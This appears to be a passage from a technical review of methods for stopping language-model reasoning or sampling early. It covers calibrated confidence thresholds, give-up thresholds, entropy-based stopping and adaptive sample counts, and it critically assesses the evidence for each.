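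The method cut the reasoning tokens used by three reasoning models with 32 to 70 billion parameters by up to 60%, with no loss of performance, on questions like those in its training data. That figure comes from only 50 test questions, so an error rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also tested one model on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 without recalibrating, and the saving was at most 20%. The correctness classifier was overconfident in both tests, while the match classifier generally stayed within its limits on the new benchmarks.

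Hidden states aren't necessarily a better signal than provisional answers. Dong and colleagues' linear classifier on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B saved 14.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the static budget and well below the 25.2% of their main rule.

### Giving up on unlikely questions

Most stopping rules wait for the model to become confident, so on a question it can't solve, they may run to the end of the token limit. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, added a lower threshold at which the system gives up. This threshold rises as the trace gets longer, so the model must become steadily more confident to continue:

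threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(w − sB))).

Here w is the number of tokens so far, B is the maximum, and l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold. c controls how steeply the threshold rises, and s controls how late. With l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001, s = 0.5 and B = 10,000, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. If the model's confidence stays at 0.5, the system abandons the trace after about 5,200 tokens.

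Each threshold has its own loss. The upper threshold's loss is 1 if the system stops with a wrong answer, even if full reasoning would also have been wrong. The lower threshold's loss is the share of provisional answers from the stopping point onward that are right. If only the last two of ten such answers are right, the loss is 0.2, even though full reasoning would have returned the right answer. A 5% limit on this loss can therefore allow more than 5% of answers to be lost.

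To calibrate the thresholds, Wang and colleagues added a margin for chance to the risk measured at each one and kept only the thresholds whose adjusted risk was within the limit. With 50 calibration questions from AIME, the risk on new questions stayed below the target. Without the margin, it often exceeded the target.

The lower threshold saved little when three-quarters of the questions were solvable. When half or fewer were, it reduced token use considerably at similar accuracy, because the upper threshold alone left many traces running to the limit. When the system gives up, the user also learns that it has no answer. The rule from Dong and colleagues can stop on the same unsolvable questions, but it returns a wrong answer without flagging it.

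The researchers chose the upper threshold before the lower one, which they acknowledge costs the guarantee some theoretical rigor. The lower threshold could break the limit on the upper one if it stopped more solvable questions than unsolvable ones, though they consider this likely only under an extreme change in the questions. The method also assumes that each risk only rises or only falls as its threshold increases.

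### Stopping on low entropy

*Think Just Enough* tests a simpler rule that doesn't certify a limit on lost answers. The model can reason in up to four steps of 8,192 tokens each. Reasoning stops after the first step if the mean token entropy is below the average for correct answers. The paper suggests estimating this average from as few as five to ten examples. With three open-weight models on AIME and GPQA Diamond, the rule reportedly saved about 25% to 50% of computation, with no loss of accuracy in the main results.

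Every AIME saving in those main results equals a whole number of questions out of 30, which suggests that it measures the share of questions stopped early rather than tokens saved. The tests were also too small to rule out a meaningful loss. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance and no answer had been lost, 30 questions could certify only that the loss rate was at most about 9.5%. Unchanged accuracy is even weaker evidence, because new right answers can offset lost ones.

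How well the rule works also depends on the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, which had no specialized reasoning training, mean entropy was 0.242 for right answers and 0.255 for wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An entropy threshold would stop that model almost regardless of whether its answer was right.

### Predicting whether more samples will correct an answer

*AERA* (Wang, Tsang and Qian, 2026) applies a similar idea to repeated attempts. It starts with four sampled answers to a question and can increase the number to 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. At each stage, a small neural network estimates whether more sampling is worthwhile, using 55 inputs that include how much the answers agree, how that agreement has recently changed and how similar the responses are in meaning.

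In principle, the target is the value of further computation minus a penalty for the compute used. In the tests, it was only whether the current answer is wrong and the answer at some later size is right. Harmful and useless computation therefore get the same label, as in DIAL.

In 792 steps from one size to the next on GPQA Diamond, the selected answer changed from wrong to right 42 times and from right to wrong 14 times. In six of those 14 cases, agreement rose as the answer became wrong, so a rule that stops when agreement is high could select the wrong answer.

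The network's predictions were informative. On GPQA Diamond, it reached 38.4% accuracy with an average of 34 samples, compared with 33.9% when the researchers shuffled the same sample counts among the questions. But when they chose thresholds on separate calibration data, an older rule based on the vote counts of the two leading answers did better on that benchmark.

On 300 new GSM8K questions, the system reached 92.6% accuracy and generated 96% fewer tokens than taking 128 samples, which reached 93.0%. But always taking four samples reached 92.5%, and the system stopped at four on 283 of the 300 questions, so almost all of the saving was available without a prediction.
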